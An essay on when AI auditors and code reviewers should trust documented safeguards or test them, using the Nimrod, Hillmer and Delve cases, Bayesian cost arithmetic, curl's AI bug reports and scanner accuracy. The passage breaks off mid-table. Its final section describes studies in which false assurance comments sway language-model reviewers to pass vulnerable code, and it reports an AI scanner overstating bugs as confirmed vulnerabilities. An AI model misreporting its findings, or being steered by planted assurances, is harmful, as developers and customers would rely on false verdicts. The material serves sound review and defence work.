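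Managers who sign a representation letter are accountable for it, which gives them some reason to take care. Nobody signs a code comment, and its author may be another AI. So any weight the letter has because of its signature doesn't transfer to the comment, although it may transfer to the management assertion in a SOC 2 report.

The preference for written over spoken evidence needs rethinking too. In the FRC's example, a record made at a meeting is more reliable than a later spoken account of the meeting. An AI reviewer receives both as text, and text now takes very little effort to produce. The useful part of the rule is about when and how the record was made. A log entry the gateway wrote as it handled a request is better evidence than a paragraph an engineer or a model wrote months later.

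The rules about direct evidence, relevance, copies and repetition apply best to AI auditors, because they don't depend on who the auditor is. They address how a false statement can reach a reader and go unnoticed, which happens in the same ways for a partner in an audit firm and a language model. They help even when the reviewer is a copy of the model that wrote the comment about the gateway. The copy's agreement adds almost no evidence, but if it logs in as the wrong customer and receives an invoice, that result is as good as anyone's, because the gateway's response doesn't depend on what the model believed.

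## Documented safeguards that were not there, and the signs

The engineers who wrote that the gateway keeps customers' data apart believed it, but a reviewer can disprove the claim with one request. Other false assurances have lasted for years, even when several organisations were responsible for checking them. The first of the three cases below is an aircraft accident, and an official inquiry established what was missing. The other two, about cloud software and compliance reports, rest on allegations.

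### The safety case for Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006 the RAF lost Nimrod XV230, a maritime reconnaissance aircraft, over Helmand province in Afghanistan. The aircraft had just refuelled in the air when fuel reached a hot-air pipe low in the fuselage and caught fire. All 14 people on board died. The defence secretary asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate, and his report, *The Nimrod Review*, was published in October 2009.

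The aircraft had a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Regulations had required one for military aircraft since 2002. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did the first two phases of the work, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team did the third. The technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser.

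*MASSC Issue 3*, a UK manual on safety cases for military aircraft, reports that the Nimrod safety case listed a fire detection and suppression system as protection in a part of the fuselage that had neither. The safety case also said that the hot-air pipe was used only while the engines were starting, but crews routinely used it throughout the flight. It described the pipe as insulated, but the insulation had gaps and was in poor condition in places. It estimated that a fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours, or 114 years of continuous flying. By 2006 the Nimrods in service had a leak about once a fortnight.

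Haddon-Cave (2017) describes the first error differently in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, saying the safety case did not address the absence of a suppression system. On either account, a reader of the safety case would not have learned that the crew could not put out a fire there.

The project team and everyone who flew in the Nimrods relied on BAE's safety case, though very few people at the aircraft's home base knew it existed. According to Haddon-Cave, the team accepted it as complete during a PowerPoint presentation.

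The Nimrod safety case was far from complete. In the review's executive summary, which a training firm reproduces as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Haddon-Cave found that BAE had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The two groups overlapped, and the fire hazard from the hot-air pipe was in both. He concluded that BAE deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards it had left in this state. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports. The project team did not read them carefully, and later classed the fire hazard as "Tolerable".

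Simple checks would have exposed most of these problems. Somebody could have opened the compartment on the ground and looked for detectors and extinguishers. A flight engineer could have said when the pipe was hot, and the maintenance records listed the leaks. Anyone who read the reports could have counted the open hazards. An AI auditor with the full reports could do that count in seconds, but one with only the slides from the handover meeting would know no more than the project team did.

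Those involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. The false entry about fire suppression may have made matters worse. *MASSC Issue 3* points out that such a claim could discourage anyone from thinking further about the fire, since a reader who believes a system will put it out has less reason to ask how it might start. A code comment saying that an earlier function has checked the input could have the same effect on a reviewer.

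Haddon-Cave still called safety cases "invaluable" in 2017. He had recommended making them shorter and writing them with the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also wanted them renamed "risk cases", so that writers would start from the dangers instead of assuming safety.

### The Hillmer indictment

The second case comes from FedRAMP, the US programme for government cloud services. A provider describes its safeguards in a system security plan, and an approved outside assessor examines them at three stages.

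In December 2025 a grand jury indicted Danielle Hillmer, a former senior manager at a government contractor in Virginia, on charges of wire fraud, major government fraud and obstructing federal audits. The US Department of Justice's *Senior Manager for Government Contractor Charged in Cybersecurity Fraud Scheme* (2025) notes that an indictment is only an allegation and that the law presumes her innocent. This account is the prosecution's.

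The plans allegedly described several safeguards as "fully implemented", including multi-factor authentication, automated account management and continuous monitoring, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's June 2026 opinion in *United States of America v. Danielle Hillmer*. Prosecutors also say that Hillmer's presentations used old diagrams of the platform's architecture, which falsely implied that the platform still had various technologies.

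Assessors, authorising officials and the US Army received these materials. The law firm WSGR counted six agencies that used or planned to use the platform, under contracts and subcontracts worth about $250 million.

According to the indictment, the platform lacked required access controls, logging and monitoring. An employee allegedly warned Hillmer repeatedly that the platform did not comply. An outside firm allegedly told her that the company had failed to properly implement more than a hundred controls and readiness requirements.

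If the prosecutors are right, an assessor could have found some of this by trying to log in with only a password, or by triggering an event and then checking for it in the central log. But Hillmer also allegedly told others to hide the true state of the system during tests and demonstrations. To avoid seeing only what the company picked, an assessor could choose accounts from a full list of users and name them only when the test begins.

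The assessor could also have compared the plan with the company's private records. The government says the outside firm's report and the company's spreadsheets, which tracked whether it had implemented its controls, show what was missing. A reviewer who suspects nothing can still ask for such a tracker, because honest companies usually have one. A dishonest manager could refuse, or edit it first, but an edited tracker would have to match the work orders, emails and consultants' reports that refer to the same gaps.

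Hillmer's lawyers argued that the indictment did not specify which statements and controls were at issue. Prosecutors had named five families of controls, in which the defence counted about 67 controls. The court held that she had enough information to prepare a defence and refused to order a fuller list. It did not decide whether any statement was false. Disputes like this are likely whenever a document says "fully implemented" about something as broad as access control, because people must first agree on what the words covered.

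### The accusations against Delve

Delve is a start-up that sells software for obtaining SOC 2 reports, ISO 27001 certificates and similar proofs of compliance. In March 2026 an anonymous author who worked for one of its customers accused it of faking much of the work (deepdelver, 2026, *Delve*). According to the author, Delve "flat-out denied everything" when customers asked, and said jealous competitors were trying to discredit it. The accusations therefore come from one side of a dispute, and from someone with a grievance. In their favour, the author links to leaked reports and says that anyone with access to the platform can repeat the checks.

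The documents included a "trust page", a public web page listing a company's security measures. The author says Delve's software offered a full one on the first day, before the customer had done any work. The page listed a penetration test, in which hired testers try to break in, and simulations of recovering lost data. The software also supplied board meeting minutes, ten default risks for the risk assessment and three ready-made security incidents, all of which the customer could accept with a click.

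Other companies relied on these documents when they bought from Delve's customers, and the author's employer used its trust page to help close deals. Delve's customers also relied on the documents if they believed they had become compliant.

The author's company had scanned its systems for known weaknesses but had never had the penetration test or simulated a recovery. Some of its laptops had no disk encryption, yet Delve approved the company under US health-privacy rules. The list on the trust page was the same before and after the work. The gravest accusation is that Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions before anyone independent had reviewed the evidence, and that it produced identical reports for all its clients, which audit firms then signed.

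A buyer could test the trust page by asking for the penetration test report, which should name the testers and give the dates and findings. They could check the board minutes by asking a director what the board had discussed. The audit reports are harder to test from outside, but two customers could compare theirs, as several did for this article, or a buyer could ask the audit firm how it chose the records it examined.

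The author admits that the company adopted security policies it knew were inaccurate, because nobody had time to rewrite them. The low price was another warning. By the author's account, Delve first asked $15,000 for SOC 2, then came down to $6,000 and added ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if the whole fee had gone to the testers, they would have earned $30 an hour, with nothing left for either audit.

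### How the document and the system come apart

At least four different things went wrong in these cases, or allegedly did, and a reviewer needs a different check for each.

People often write a document mainly because a rule requires one. Haddon-Cave thought the Nimrod safety case had become a "tick-box" exercise, and he found the same habit in other military safety cases. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft produced long reports in a standard format and tended to reach the answer the customer wanted. An author can do this without lying, by starting from the conclusion that the system is safe and collecting material that fits. A reviewer can ask for something the rule did not demand, such as the conditions under which the safeguard would fail. Authors who have studied the safeguard can usually answer, while those who have only filled in the form have to go and find out. *MASSC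 Issue 3* notes that a sound safety argument can exist without a report, so poor paperwork does not by itself show that a safeguard is missing.

A deliberately false statement to an assessor is a different problem. More questions to the same person will produce more false answers, possibly more convincing ones, so the assessor needs evidence that this person did not select and could not easily change. BAE's conduct at the Nimrod handover was close to deliberate falsehood. Haddon-Cave found that the company gave a misleading impression and kept quiet about the open hazards, which anyone could have found by reading its reports.

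Some examiners sign without examining. QinetiQ did this with the Nimrod, and deepdelver accuses Delve's audit firms of the same. As with a manager's sign-off, the reviewer should look for evidence of the examiner's work, such as which records they chose to test.

An examiner can also review a product properly, raise objections, and still approve it. Dudley and Burke (2026), in *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit.”*, report that FedRAMP's reviewers questioned the "lack of proper detailed security documentation" for a large Microsoft cloud product in 2024. Microsoft had not fully explained how it protects sensitive information as it moves between servers, and the reviewers could not vouch for the product's security, but FedRAMP authorised it anyway. Someone who knows only that the product is authorised would not know about the reviewers' concerns.

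The remaining mechanism is that a true statement becomes false as the system changes. The Nimrod's insulation deteriorated as the aircraft aged, while the safety case still described the pipe as insulated. Haddon-Cave calls safety cases for old aircraft "archaeology" because compiling them often meant working from design documents that were decades old. Everyone involved may be honest and the original test may have been good, so a reviewer who looks only for carelessness or deceit will miss the problem. A reviewer can catch it by comparing the date of the statement with the history of changes since then. This check would not have caught the missing fire suppression, which had never been there.

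A reviewer often can't tell from the documents alone why a documented safeguard is missing. The old diagrams in the Hillmer case could be a deception, as prosecutors say, but an old diagram in another company's file is usually just outdated. An AI auditor that finds a mismatch can report it without guessing at motives.

### Signs in the documents

Each of these mechanisms makes certain features of a document more likely, but all of those features also occur in honest documents, some very often.

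**A conclusion older than its evidence.** If the author's account is right, the Delve trust page is the clearest example, because it listed completed measures before the customer had started work and never changed afterward. In an audit file, the equivalent is a conclusion dated 3 March about logs exported on 10 March. Dates can mislead, however. Examiners prepare drafts from earlier reports, and a file may keep the creation date of its template. A copied log may show the date it was copied, not the date the gateway wrote it. It is better to check whether the conclusion changed at all once the evidence arrived.

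**The same wording for different clients.** *MASSC Issue 3* advises organisations to be concerned when every safety case in a field starts to look the same, because their writers may have stopped thinking about the particular system. But honest examiners also share wording, since the AICPA publishes a model SOC 2 report and any audit firm will describe a common test in the same sentence each time. Shared wording is suspicious mainly in passages that should differ between clients, such as the description of the system, the records tested and the results.

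Identical wording can be weak or strong evidence that a report is false, depending on what is repeated. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10 of 100 reports are false. All 10 have boilerplate opinions, but so do 45 of the 90 genuine ones. A report with a boilerplate opinion then has a 10 in 55 chance of being false, or 18%, which is not much above the 10% that the reviewer started with. Suppose also that 8 of the false reports and only 1 of the genuine ones repeat another client's test results, including the same typing error. A report with that feature has an 8 in 9 chance of being false, or 89%.

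**No exceptions anywhere.** According to the Delve article, when its author worried that ready-made evidence would fail an audit, Delve allegedly replied that it had never failed one and that auditors had never flagged a problem with its process. People forget things, so a year of manual checks without a lapse is a little surprising, and the same result for hundreds of companies is very surprising. For one small company, a clean record may be accurate. For example, if no employees left during the year, there were no leavers whose access could have been removed late. An automated safeguard may also have run correctly every time. The reviewer should therefore find out how often something could have gone wrong.

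A document can list exceptions even if the review behind it was careless. BAE's reports on the Nimrod listed many hazards as still open, as an honest report on an unfinished analysis would, but the project team and QinetiQ signed off the work. When a document lists open items, the reviewer should check what happened to them.

**A status with no mechanism.** "Fully implemented" and "mitigated" show that somebody is satisfied, but not what the safeguard does. *MASSC Issue 3* describes safety cases that claim "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and refer the reader to the hazard log, where the position is less simple. Summaries have to be short and the detail may be in an appendix, so the reviewer should follow the reference before drawing a conclusion. If it leads to another summary, or to a log with 40% of its entries open, the status is weak evidence that the safeguard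 exists.

**No sign of input from the people who run the system.** According to *MASSC Issue 3*, talking to a crew would have exposed the error about the Nimrod's hot-air pipe. Signs of such a conversation include operating detail, complaints and known workarounds. Their absence is weak evidence, because an author may have consulted operators without writing it down. In software, the developer who wrote a note may also run the gateway.

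**Details from an earlier version.** A diagram may show a component that the company has since replaced, or a policy may name a manager who left two years ago. Such details show that nobody has updated that part of the document, though the claim about the safeguard may still be correct. A recent date can also mislead, because a company can reissue a document every January without checking it.

**A conflict with another record** is usually the most informative sign. The Nimrod safety case rated fuel leaks as improbable when the maintenance records showed one a fortnight. In the Hillmer case, prosecutors cite the company's own tracking spreadsheets to dispute plans that described controls as fully implemented. The reviewer still has to find out which record is wrong, since a tracker may list a finished safeguard as unfinished because nobody closed the item.

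A document's length and polish are hardly signs that the safeguard it describes exists. Haddon-Cave complained in 2017 that authors padded safety cases to give them a "thud factor", and warned that complicated diagrams can give a false sense of comfort. Length used to show at least that somebody had spent time on a document, but a language model can now produce a hundred pages about a safeguard, with diagrams, for very little money.

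Language models will also make identical wording a weaker sign of false reports, because a supplier could have a model rephrase each report, invent a different sample for each client and add two harmless exceptions. It would be harder to make the invented sample agree with records that other people keep, such as the payroll or the cloud provider's logs. AI auditors are well suited to making these comparisons across thousands of documents, but only if their builders give them reports from several clients, so that they can notice repeated typing errors, and some records from outside the reports.

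A document with none of these signs may still be wrong, because an honest and careful author can misunderstand a system. The engineers' note about the gateway shows two of the signs, since it is old and doesn't describe a mechanism, but so do many accurate architecture notes.

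## Deciding when to rely on a claim and when to test it

An old architecture note that describes no mechanism may still be accurate, so the reviewer of the invoice export has to decide how much to believe it and whether a test is worth the effort. Simple arithmetic helps with both decisions. The figures for the invoice example are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for gateways like this one, but the decision does not depend on their exact values.

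### How much the note adds

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which new evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds, which divide the chance that something is true by the chance that it is false. A 70% chance is odds of 70 to 30, or 2.33. In this form the rule is:

```
odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = chance of seeing this evidence if the safeguard works
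                   ÷ chance of seeing it if the safeguard does not work
```

Suppose the reviewer starts with a 70% chance that an ownership check works on the export route, and that engineers write a note like this one for 95% of systems where the check works and for 60% of systems where it doesn't. The 60% is high because engineers usually describe the system they meant to build, and most of those with a faulty gateway don't know it is faulty. The likelihood ratio is 95 divided by 60, or 1.58. The odds rise from 2.33 to 3.69, and the chance that the check works rises from 70% to 79%. So the note is fairly weak evidence that the check works.

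Next, the reviewer logs in as one customer and requests another's invoice. Suppose a working check refuses such a request 99% of the time. The other 1% allows for mistakes in the test, such as using two accounts that belong to the same customer. Without a working check, the system might still refuse 5% of the time, perhaps because the test account can't export anything. A refusal has a likelihood ratio of 19.8 and raises the chance that a working check exists from 79% to 98.7%. If the reviewer receives the invoice instead, as it would from the vendor's gateway, the chance drops to about 4%.

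A copy of the note's sentence in the vendor's setup guide has a likelihood ratio of 1, because somebody could paste it there just as easily whether or not the gateway works. The chance that the gateway works therefore stays at 79%. A reviewer that overlooks the copying and multiplies the odds by 1.58 for each of the sentence's nine appearances will reach 99.3%. It would then be more confident than after seeing the gateway actually refuse a request, even though nobody had sent one.

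Many real documents fall somewhere between a copy and an independent account, because the author checked a little and copied the rest.

### What each mistake costs

The reviewer can't decide from the 79% alone, because some mistakes do much more harm than others. Suppose a missed defect creates 100 hours of work, a false finding creates 5 and a test takes 1. The units could also be hundreds of dollars, because only the proportions matter.

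| What the reviewer does | Where the cost comes from | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the note | A 21.3% chance of missing a defect | 21.3 |
| Reports a defect without testing | A 78.7% chance of a false finding | 3.9 |
| Tests, then goes by the result | 1 for the test, 1.06 for defects it fails to catch, 0.04 for false findings | 2.1 |

Testing has the lowest expected loss here. Accepting the note would be better only if the chance that the check is absent were below about 1.1%. For the note alone to bring the chance that low, the reviewer would already have to be about 98% sure that the check exists before reading the note. So it hardly matters whether 70% was the right starting point. Even a reviewer that starts at 95% should test, because there is still a 3.2% chance that the check is absent after it reads the note.

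After one refusal, the chance that the safeguard is absent is 1.3%, so a second test is just about worthwhile. It should use different accounts, because the same request from the same accounts would probably repeat any mistake in the first test.

The costs affect the decision more than the starting point does. Suppose the claim is that the gateway limits each customer to a hundred exports an hour, and missing a failure there costs only 2. Accepting the claim then costs 0.4 on average and testing it costs 1.1, so the reviewer should accept it. With the other figures unchanged, accepting is best whenever a missed defect costs less than about 5. Similarly, under the PCAOB's AS 2201, financial auditors need not test a control if its failure could not reasonably lead to a material error in the accounts. If two controls do the same job, they need not test both unless the company needs the duplication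 itself.

A shared safeguard, by contrast, favors testing. Suppose fifty functions rely on the gateway's check, so the loss from either kind of mistake is fifty times as large, while the loss from running one test is still 1. The reviewer should then accept the claim untested only if the chance that the check is absent is below about 0.07%.

If a test costs more than about 2.8, the lowest-cost option in the table is to report a defect without testing, even though nearly four in five such reports would be false. In that case, it is better for the reviewer to report the safeguard as claimed but unconfirmed.

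### How often claimed safeguards are missing

The 21.3% in the table is the share of notes like this one that would be false. If somebody had measured that share directly, the reviewer could use the measured figure and skip the Bayes step. It should not adjust that figure again because the note exists, since the figure already covers only cases where somebody made the claim.

The best-known figures come from US defence contractors, which must meet the 110 security requirements in NIST SP 800-171 if they hold certain sensitive government information. For years the Pentagon mostly left them to assess themselves, though a Pentagon centre called DIBCAC also assesses some of them itself. Its director said three-quarters of the 220 contractors it had assessed over three years had failed to implement the baseline safeguards, according to README's *Thousands of Pentagon contractors could buckle under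 cybersecurity push*, an article from about 2022.

Three-quarters of the contractors failed, but the share of claimed safeguards that were missing could be much smaller, because a contractor fails if it misses one requirement out of 110. If each of the 165 failing contractors had missed only one, 0.7% of all the requirements checked would have been unmet, and if each had missed twenty, about 14% would have been. The director's figure is consistent with both. It also does not show how the results compare with what these contractors had reported about themselves, although all of them were under contract to meet the requirements.

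The Pentagon's inspector general (DoD OIG) had found similar problems. For a 2019 audit, it picked 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth $1 million or more and assessed the safeguards at nine of the 26. The sample was not statistical, so it can't be used to estimate how common the problems were across all those contractors. In a later audit, DoD OIG (2022) attributed the gaps it found to contracting officers who had not verified that contractors complied.

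Australia's national auditor has more directly compared what government bodies reported about themselves with what they could support. The government's security policy expects each body to reach the "managing" level, which requires implementing four key protections. In one audit, five of 18 bodies had rated themselves at that level but only one had appropriate evidence, according to iTnews' *Fed govt cyber resilience unchanged since last year*. In another, covered in HR Career's *Cyber immaturity revealed*, two of 19 had rated themselves at that level and both had the evidence. A 2021 audit found that two of three bodies reporting full implementation of one of the four protections had not assessed themselves accurately, according to the auditor's findings quoted in barnoldlaw (2021).

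The share of unsupported claims was 80% in one audit, 67% in another and zero in a third, but each audit covered only two to five claims, so these percentages mean very little. An organisation without evidence may also still have the safeguard. Still, organisations' ratings of themselves can clearly be wrong often enough to matter. Australia is now piloting checks on these ratings to counter what a government report calls "optimism bias", according to IDM's *Legacy IT Still Blocking Government Cyber Uplift*.

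The UK had the same experience on a larger scale. Poland's state audit office, NIK, quotes figures from the UK's National Audit Office (NAO) showing that 35 departments assessed 72 of their critical computer systems from April 2023 to July 2024, and that independent reviewers then examined 58 of them. The NAO found that the government was less resilient to cyberattack than it had previously estimated. Computer Weekly reported that Vincent Devine, a senior security official, told MPs the government was "probably unrealistic in relying upon self-assessment".

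People sometimes doubt their own claims. In a May 2026 survey of 302 US defence contractors, the average score they gave themselves was 51 out of a possible 110, up from 33 a year earlier. Over the same year, the share who were very or extremely confident that their score was accurate fell from 89% to 65%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (2026). MeriTalk reported from the same survey that, of those that had been through an outside assessment, 63% said they passed at the first attempt and nearly all had paid for help preparing. A reviewer can use such doubts by asking whoever made a claim how sure they are, and why.

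These figures cover whole organisations and long lists of requirements, and in most of them a single gap counts as a failure, so they don't measure the chance that one sentence about one gateway is false. They are a good reason not to take "we comply with everything" on trust. For narrower claims, the reviewer's builder would do better to record every claim the reviewer tests and the result. Where the stakes are high, only a long record justifies skipping tests. If 270 tests in a row find the safeguard working, the builder can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1.1% of such claims are false, which is the point at which accepting a claim becomes better than testing it.

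### Deciding by the stakes alone

Under the Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), who checks a contractor's claims depends on how sensitive the contractor's information is. *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, describes the scheme's three levels. Contractors with only routine contract information assess themselves every year against 15 requirements. Those with more sensitive information must meet 110, and if the information relates to defence, an accredited outside firm must assess them every three years. Contractors with the most critical information must meet 24 more requirements, and the Pentagon's own assessment centre, DIBCAC, assesses them. The Pentagon estimated that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on the type.

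Like the invoice calculation, this calls for more expensive tests where a missed defect would do more harm. But the Pentagon sets the level of assessment by the sensitivity of the information and doesn't consider how likely a particular contractor's claim is to be false, so a careless contractor gets the same assessment as a careful one with the same kind of contract. The rule is easy to apply and hard to dispute, which probably matters more for some 200,000 companies than for an AI reviewer that can adjust its estimate for each claim.

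Cost alone can also determine whether a claim is tested. On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, suspended the phase that would have made the outside assessments compulsory from November. While it reviews the scheme, it is relying on self-assessments and selected government-led assessments (Department of War, 2026). One aim of the review is to lower barriers for smaller businesses. Running fewer tests saves money immediately, but it doesn't make the contractors' claims more accurate.

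### What a false finding costs

The figure of 5 for a false finding may look small, and a reviewer that took it at face value would report a great deal. The maintainers of curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data, have had to deal with many such reports. Their experience concerns security flaws in general, not only missing safeguards, but dealing with a report takes much the same work.

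In January 2026, curl received seven reports within sixteen hours, bringing the total since New Year to 20. According to ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*, some described real bugs but none described a vulnerability. Many of the reports in that period were careless AI output. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, ended the cash rewards for reports at the end of the month.

The quality of the reports then improved quickly. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April about 15 or 16% of them described a confirmed vulnerability. That rate was at least as high as before AI tools became common, even though almost every reporter now used AI. But reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025. By late May there was more than one a day, and Stenberg wrote in a post quoted by Willison (2026) that he was working more than ever. Curl's maintainers refused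 all vulnerability reports throughout July so that they could rest.

Accuracy didn't solve the problem of volume, because with 15% accuracy the maintainers still have to work through six or seven reports to find one vulnerability, and each may run to hundreds of lines.

An AI's label also needs checking. In May, Anthropic's model Mythos scanned 178,000 lines of curl's code (Stenberg, 2026, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*). Its report listed five "Confirmed security vulnerabilities", and Stenberg found it "a little amusing" that the AI had done the confirming (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *curl Removes Bug Bounties*). Security Affairs' *The world's most "Dangerous" AI, Anthropic's Mythos, found only one flaw* reports that one vulnerability, of low severity, remained after the maintainers' review.

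A larger batch came in November, when OSS-Scanner, Anthropic's service for scanning open-source projects, sent an email announcing 45 vulnerabilities. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three more were not bugs, and in the remaining one the AI had the issue backwards, so its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about. If a busy developer accepts such a fix, a false finding can introduce a vulnerability as well as waste reading time.

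Stenberg still considers these reports high-quality, because 41 of the 45 identified something real. He objects mainly that the AI too readily labels bugs as vulnerabilities. The project had also recently tightened its criteria for vulnerabilities, which lowered the confirmed share.

Whether such a batch is worth sending depends on how much harm a missed vulnerability would do. If a missed defect is weighted at 100 and a false finding at 5, reports are worth making when at least one in 21 is right. One in nine of these was right, so the batch qualifies. But 100 is probably too high for a low-severity flaw. At 20, one report in five would have to be right, and the batch falls short unless the ordinary bugs are valuable too.

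Curl also shows why maintainers can't ignore AI reports. In September, a researcher at Anthropic used OSS-Scanner to find one of the worst vulnerabilities in curl for years. Under rare conditions, a malicious server could run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file. Stenberg wrote, "We really cannot ignore vulnerability reports," and the maintainers brought the next release forward by two weeks to fix the flaw.

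For an AI reviewer, the loss from a false finding rises above 5 once developers have learned from false findings to close reports unread. Suppose the vendor's developers close half of the untested reports unread. Half of the real defects the reviewer reported without a test then stay in the code. The average loss from reporting the invoice export without a test rises from 3.9 to 14.6, most of the way to the loss from saying nothing.

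Much of this work is avoidable. Stenberg asks reporters to include a reproducer, a script that the maintainers can run to see the problem happen. He notes that without one, the maintainers have to write it themselves. AI tools now often produce good reproducers. In the invoice case, the reproducer is the request that fetched the wrong customer's invoice, so the reviewer that tested already has it.

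Stenberg also asks reporters to read the documentation first, because people often report behaviour that it describes or warns against. An accurate note about a check the reviewer can't see prevents false reports in the same way, which is a good reason to give documents some trust.

### A scanner's verdict is a claim too

A reviewer short of time might accept a security scanner's result instead of testing. Scanners have no stake in the outcome and apply the same rules every time, so their results look more like evidence than an engineer's note does. Firouzi and Ghafari measured how good that evidence is for two popular scanners, CodeQL and Semgrep, in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026).

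Researchers examined 1,080 pieces of Python code written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, ten for each of 108 tasks. Each task was designed to elicit one particular security weakness. A trained reviewer checked every piece for that weakness, and another independently checked one piece per task. The two agreed closely. By their judgment, 61% of the pieces were secure.

Semgrep passed 60% of the pieces, which looks almost exactly right, but it often passed the wrong ones. CodeQL passed 80%. In the table, recall is the share of weak pieces that a tool flagged, and precision is the share of its flags that were right.

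| Tool | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 34% | 67% |
| Semgrep | 54% | 52% |
| Both tools flag the piece | 30% | 76% |

From these figures one can work out what a clean result is worth. Before any scan, a piece had a 61% chance of being secure. After a clean result the chance was about 68% with CodeQL and 70% with Semgrep. The likelihood ratios are roughly 1.35 and 1.5, so a clean scan was slightly weaker evidence than the engineers' note in the invoice example. (Firouzi and Ghafari also report that the tools matched the human verdict on 61% and 65% of pieces. Those figures differ by a few points from what the recall and precision imply, so all of these numbers are best read as approximate.)

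Scanner warnings also need checking. About half of Semgrep's warnings and a third of CodeQL's were wrong, and when both tools flagged the same piece of code, they were still wrong about a quarter of the time. An AI reviewer that passed these warnings on untested would add false alarms to the warnings developers already have to review.

The study covers only one language and code from one older model. The human reviewers looked only for the weakness that each task targeted, so a flag for some other problem could have been correct. The tools may do better or worse on a large real system, but a builder can measure the same things on their own code by having people check a few hundred results. Until somebody does, the claim that "the scan was clean" has an unknown, though probably modest, likelihood ratio.

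### Relying on a test that someone else ran

Often the reviewer can't test a safeguard, but someone else can or already has. Financial auditors face this regularly, and the PCAOB allows them to use tests by the company's internal auditors, its other staff or outside parties that management hired. The auditor must judge whether those people are competent and objective. If they are poor on either count, the auditor should not use their work. The riskier the control, the more of the testing the auditor should do personally.

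Bayes' rule explains these conditions. A reported success is strong evidence only if the tester would be much less likely to report it when the safeguard is broken than when it works. Suppose a member of the gateway team says they tried the wrong-customer request and the gateway refused it. If the check is missing, a careful tester might still report a refusal 5% of the time, while someone who is in a hurry, or who would have to fix the problem, might do so 40% of the time. The careful tester's report raises the chance that the check is in place from 79% to 98.7%, as the reviewer's own test would. The other person's report raises it only to 90%, which leaves far too much risk for customers' invoices.

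The engineers who built the gateway are competent but would be testing their own work. The PCAOB normally expects people whose main job is testing, such as internal auditors, to be more competent and objective. The vendor's equivalent might be a security team that doesn't report to the head of the gateway team. Saving the request and the response also helps, because the reviewer can check them and doesn't have to trust the tester as much.

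When auditors use an outside examiner's report, the PCAOB tells them to check its period, scope and results, and to ask about the examiner's reputation, competence and independence. A Type 1 SOC 2 report doesn't test whether controls work in operation, so it can't replace the wrong-customer request.

A second safeguard can also make up for a doubtful first one. The PCAOB lets auditors count such "compensating" controls, but only if they are precise enough to catch an error that matters. Suppose the vendor sends an alert when any customer exports more than a thousand invoices in a day. That would limit a mass theft, but it wouldn't stop a customer from reading one competitor's invoice, so the reviewer should slightly lower the estimate of the harm a missed defect could do and still test the first safeguard.

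Auditors may test less in later years if earlier results were good and the control hasn't changed, but the PCAOB also tells them to vary their tests from year to year so that the company can't predict them. An AI reviewer needs to be somewhat unpredictable too. If it always accepts claims about minor safeguards, it will never find out how many are false, and developers may learn which sentences get a change through without a test. The reviewer could test a random one in twenty of the claims it would otherwise accept. If each test counts as a loss of 1, this adds an average of only 0.05 per claim. For a safeguard as minor as the hourly export limit, accepting claims has a lower expected loss than testing them until more than half are false, so even a few dozen random tests would reveal a problem large enough to change the policy.

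## What AI reviewers do when told that a check already exists

By the arithmetic above, a reviewer should give the engineers' note a little weight and then test the gateway. Three studies from 2026 tested whether language models behave like that by giving AI reviewers code, telling them in various ways that it was safe, and measuring how far their verdicts moved. Many models' verdicts moved a long way in two of the studies, but in the third no model's verdicts moved by more than chance could explain.

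Other researchers have shown that people can deliberately exploit this tendency to get flawed code approved. But an honest mistake like the engineers' may cause the same harm.

### The same function with true and false notes

Liu and Gao took C and C++ functions from PrimeVul, a public collection of security fixes. Each fix provides a pair of versions of a function, the flawed one from before the repair and the repaired one. A reviewer that analyzes the code correctly should label the flawed version vulnerable and the repaired version safe. The main set had 187 pairs from 60 projects, including the Linux kernel, and no function was longer than 150 lines. The flaws were mostly memory-handling errors, such as reading past the end of a block or using memory after the program has released it.

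The researchers also wrote a program that reads one function and produces notes on its risky operations. A line marked "holds here" gives a condition that is always true when execution reaches the operation, for example that an index is not negative. A line marked "concern" gives a condition the function does not guarantee.

The models then reviewed the same functions with different notes:

- no notes
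- all the true notes
- only the true notes about operations that the repair affected
- only true notes about other operations
- false assurances
- false alarms

Liu and Gao created false assurances by taking a vulnerable function and replacing each relevant concern with an invented guarantee that cited a line of code. One guarantee cited a check on line 12, where the code only returns an error value. They created false alarms by taking a repaired function and reporting that a check was missing when it was there. Anyone reading the function could refute either kind of claim. The models had to reason step by step and finish with a verdict of "vulnerable" or "safe".

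Showing AI reviewers all of the true notes barely helped, changing accuracy by two percentage points, which could easily be chance. False notes had a larger effect, which depended on which conclusion they supported.

| Model | Flaws found: true notes → false assurances | Repaired functions passed: true notes → false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75% → 64% | 67% → 79% |
| deepseek-flash, with reasoning | 87% → 90% | 37% → 55% |
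| deepseek-v4-pro, with reasoning (under 30 functions each) | 97% → 83% | 29% → 32% |
| qwen-plus | 88% → 87% | 31% → 39% |

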